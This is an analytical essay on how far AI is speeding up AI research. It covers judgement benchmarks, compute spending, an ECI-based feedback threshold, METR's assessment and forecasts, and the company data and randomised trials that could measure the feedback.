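Anthropic tested whether Claude could propose better next steps than researchers, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. Claude was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, with access to the session's outcome, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

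Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement of 13 percentage points between models is more informative, although it is only about two standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

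*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement over whole research projects. On eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research, each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

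The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the experts to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. If a company gained the same advantage on all its experiments, Greenblatt's formula, which raises compute to the power of 0.45, implies that research would go about 1.5 times as fast, on top of the gains from coding. However, companies' own researchers may be better than the recruited experts, and experiments at a company are often much larger. TasteVal also gives the model a research problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose one worth solving.

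The apparent acceleration in TasteVal depends on how the models are measured. The compute advantage of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards. When Sherburn measured the models by their final scores instead, there was no break, and the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout.

Both results can be right, because scores usually rise more slowly as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 80 points after 20 hours of computing and 82 after 40. A model that reaches 82 after 20 hours is twice as efficient, even if its final score is only a point or two higher. Efficiency is the more relevant measure when compute limits research, but it can make a small improvement in results look large.

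Anthropic warns of a similar problem with its test of training speed, where the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. Its models made a small training program about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR's best agents improved the NanoGPT program, which was already heavily optimised, by about 1.5%.

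Nobody has a good measure of whether AI can choose worthwhile problems. Anthropic has built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those preferences only about 77% of the time, so even a perfect judge might not score much higher.

### How much compute companies give to AI researchers

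A company's spending shows how much its managers think AI is worth, and may be more reliable evidence than a survey. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI didn't publish its current level. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would be a much smaller investment than a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

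One of Cunningham and colleagues' two methods for estimating AI feedback uses the share of research spending that currently goes on running AI researchers. They calculate that each extra ECI point raises research effort by between 0.15 and 0.3 times that share. If the share were 10%, each point would raise effort by 1.5–3%. They think self-sustaining acceleration requires 15% per point, and to reach that, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI.

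This method assumes that companies already divide their spending in the best way. While agents are improving so quickly, companies may be spending too little on them, in which case the method would understate the feedback. A 100-fold rise in six months suggests that OpenAI, at least, was still adjusting.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

The economists' other method uses reported productivity. With the return to research at 1, and 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, acceleration sustains itself if

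rise in research effort per ECI point > 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, the effect per point was

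ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.09, or about 9%

That is well below the threshold, but several reasonable changes to the calculation would move it.

| Change | Effect per ECI point |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Use the score of Mythos Preview, the model in Anthropic's poll | 7% |
| Allow for research also needing compute, using Greenblatt's formula | 5% |
| Count only the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 12% |

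The second row uses outside analysts' estimate that Mythos Preview scores about 161, 19 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last row is the most important because the effect has probably been rising. It was about 5% per point over the 13 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which scores 155. Anthropic's staff reported about a twofold gain with Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, which scores only six points higher. If the surveys are accurate, an average over the whole period therefore understates the recent strength of the feedback.

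The threshold is uncertain too. Faster algorithmic progress would lower it, and a weaker link between compute and ECI would raise it. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether the feedback is strong enough.

### METR's estimate and the AI Futures Project

The best evidence that AI feedback has strengthened since spring is METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

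The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's results in November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts the doubled pace, with about 80% of the acceleration credited to AI, into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. Without AI, the pace would be roughly 1.2 times the old one, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027, its earlier scenario of very rapid AI progress. All of the forecasters now expect that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

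The 1.7 comes entirely from METR's estimates, so this is not a second measurement. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.1. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the public version of METR's assessment leaves out the evidence for the conclusion that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't check the step that matters most for identifying the cause.

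By a rough calculation, the new estimate could lower the 9% to 6%. Suppose AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast in spring 2026, as Todd thought, and 1.7 times as fast in October. Anthropic's best model improved by about nine ECI points over that time. If AI's whole effect came through algorithms, the rate of algorithmic improvement rose from about 1.45 to 2.6 times normal, or 6% per ECI point.

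Diminishing returns raise that figure. With λ and β at 1, AI's contribution to research effort would have had to triple within six months, rising by about 13% per point, to produce that change. This is close enough to 15% that ordinary errors in the inputs could put the true value above or below it. METR's findings are therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but they don't show whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

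Forecasts also assume that uplift will keep growing in the same way. The preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was to estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles for coding and extend that trend until AI could replace human programmers.

METR's survey shows how much forecasts of uplift depend on the assumed trend. The median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so (uplift − 1) rose from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. Another year at that rate would bring uplift to 4.3, but the respondents expected 2.5.

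### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could settle much of this with records they already keep. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar list of the data required for their model. The table combines the items from both lists that are most directly relevant to the cause of an acceleration.

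| Figure | What it would help establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How much progress came from better algorithms | Some methods help only at large scale |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Whether research effort grew faster without AI's help | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Compute for internal AI use compared with customer use | Whether AI use in research is growing faster than the company | Customer demand also affects the ratio |
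| Compute as a share of all research spending | Whether machines are replacing people's work | Larger training runs and higher chip prices also raise it |
| Researchers' time by activity | Which work AI has taken over | Time spent doesn't measure results |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributed to algorithms | People and AI often work together |

The first two rows matter most because with them an analyst could calculate the surplus in algorithmic progress described earlier without guessing at the inputs. Existing estimates are limited. According to Cunningham and colleagues, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and nearly all the rest went to experiments, and there are no public data on what companies spend to run AI researchers.

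The measurement in the last row could link the surplus to AI. For each major improvement in a new model, a company could record when it was first proposed, who or what did the main work and how much training compute it saved. If most of the savings came from ideas that AI proposed or tested, and those ideas were first proposed after agents became useful, a catch-up in human research would be a poor explanation for the surplus.

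Headcount is of limited use as an indicator. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their tasks, but point out that people become more valuable while some essential work still depends on them. Hiring could therefore rise until shortly before full automation. For the same reason, AI could do almost all research tasks without much effect on progress, then speed it up greatly by taking over the last one.

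The main obstacle to publishing these figures is that competitors would learn about a company's resources and strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish totals for the whole industry. Outside auditors would also have to check the figures, because a company that feared regulation would have a reason to understate how much of its research is done by AI.

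### Experiments that would measure the feedback directly

Even complete records would leave some doubt about the cause, because companies adopt better AI at the same time as they hire people and buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises when AI becomes more capable. A company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others kept the previous one for a few months. This would disrupt research much less than making people work without AI, and it would measure the uncertain link in the economists' calculation.

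The trial would have to be large. If the new model scored five ECI points higher, an effect of 15% per point would make the teams with the new model about 2.2 times as productive as the others, and an effect of 9% would make them about 1.5 times as productive. To distinguish the two effects reliably, a company would need about 140 teams in each group if similar teams' output typically differed by a factor of 2.7, or about 35 if it typically differed by a factor of 1.6.

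A company could use fewer teams if it switched each team between the models being compared, or assigned models to individual tasks. It would still have to stop discoveries from spreading between the groups and decide in advance how to measure research output. The training compute saved by each team's discoveries would be a better measure than lines of code or hours.

A second kind of trial would vary people and compute instead of the model. If a company randomly gave some teams more researchers and others more compute for experiments, it could test the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, which determine how much of a large uplift translates into research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of extra people. The cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute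 or both. METR also recommends surveying managers, who may judge AI's value more accurately than the people using it.

Chan and colleagues propose comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If mixed teams did no better than AI alone, people would no longer be adding much to those tasks, though they might still be choosing which tasks to do.

A company would have to repeat the trial of stronger models with each major release, because a single trial could show that the effect was 9% per point but not whether it was rising towards 15%.
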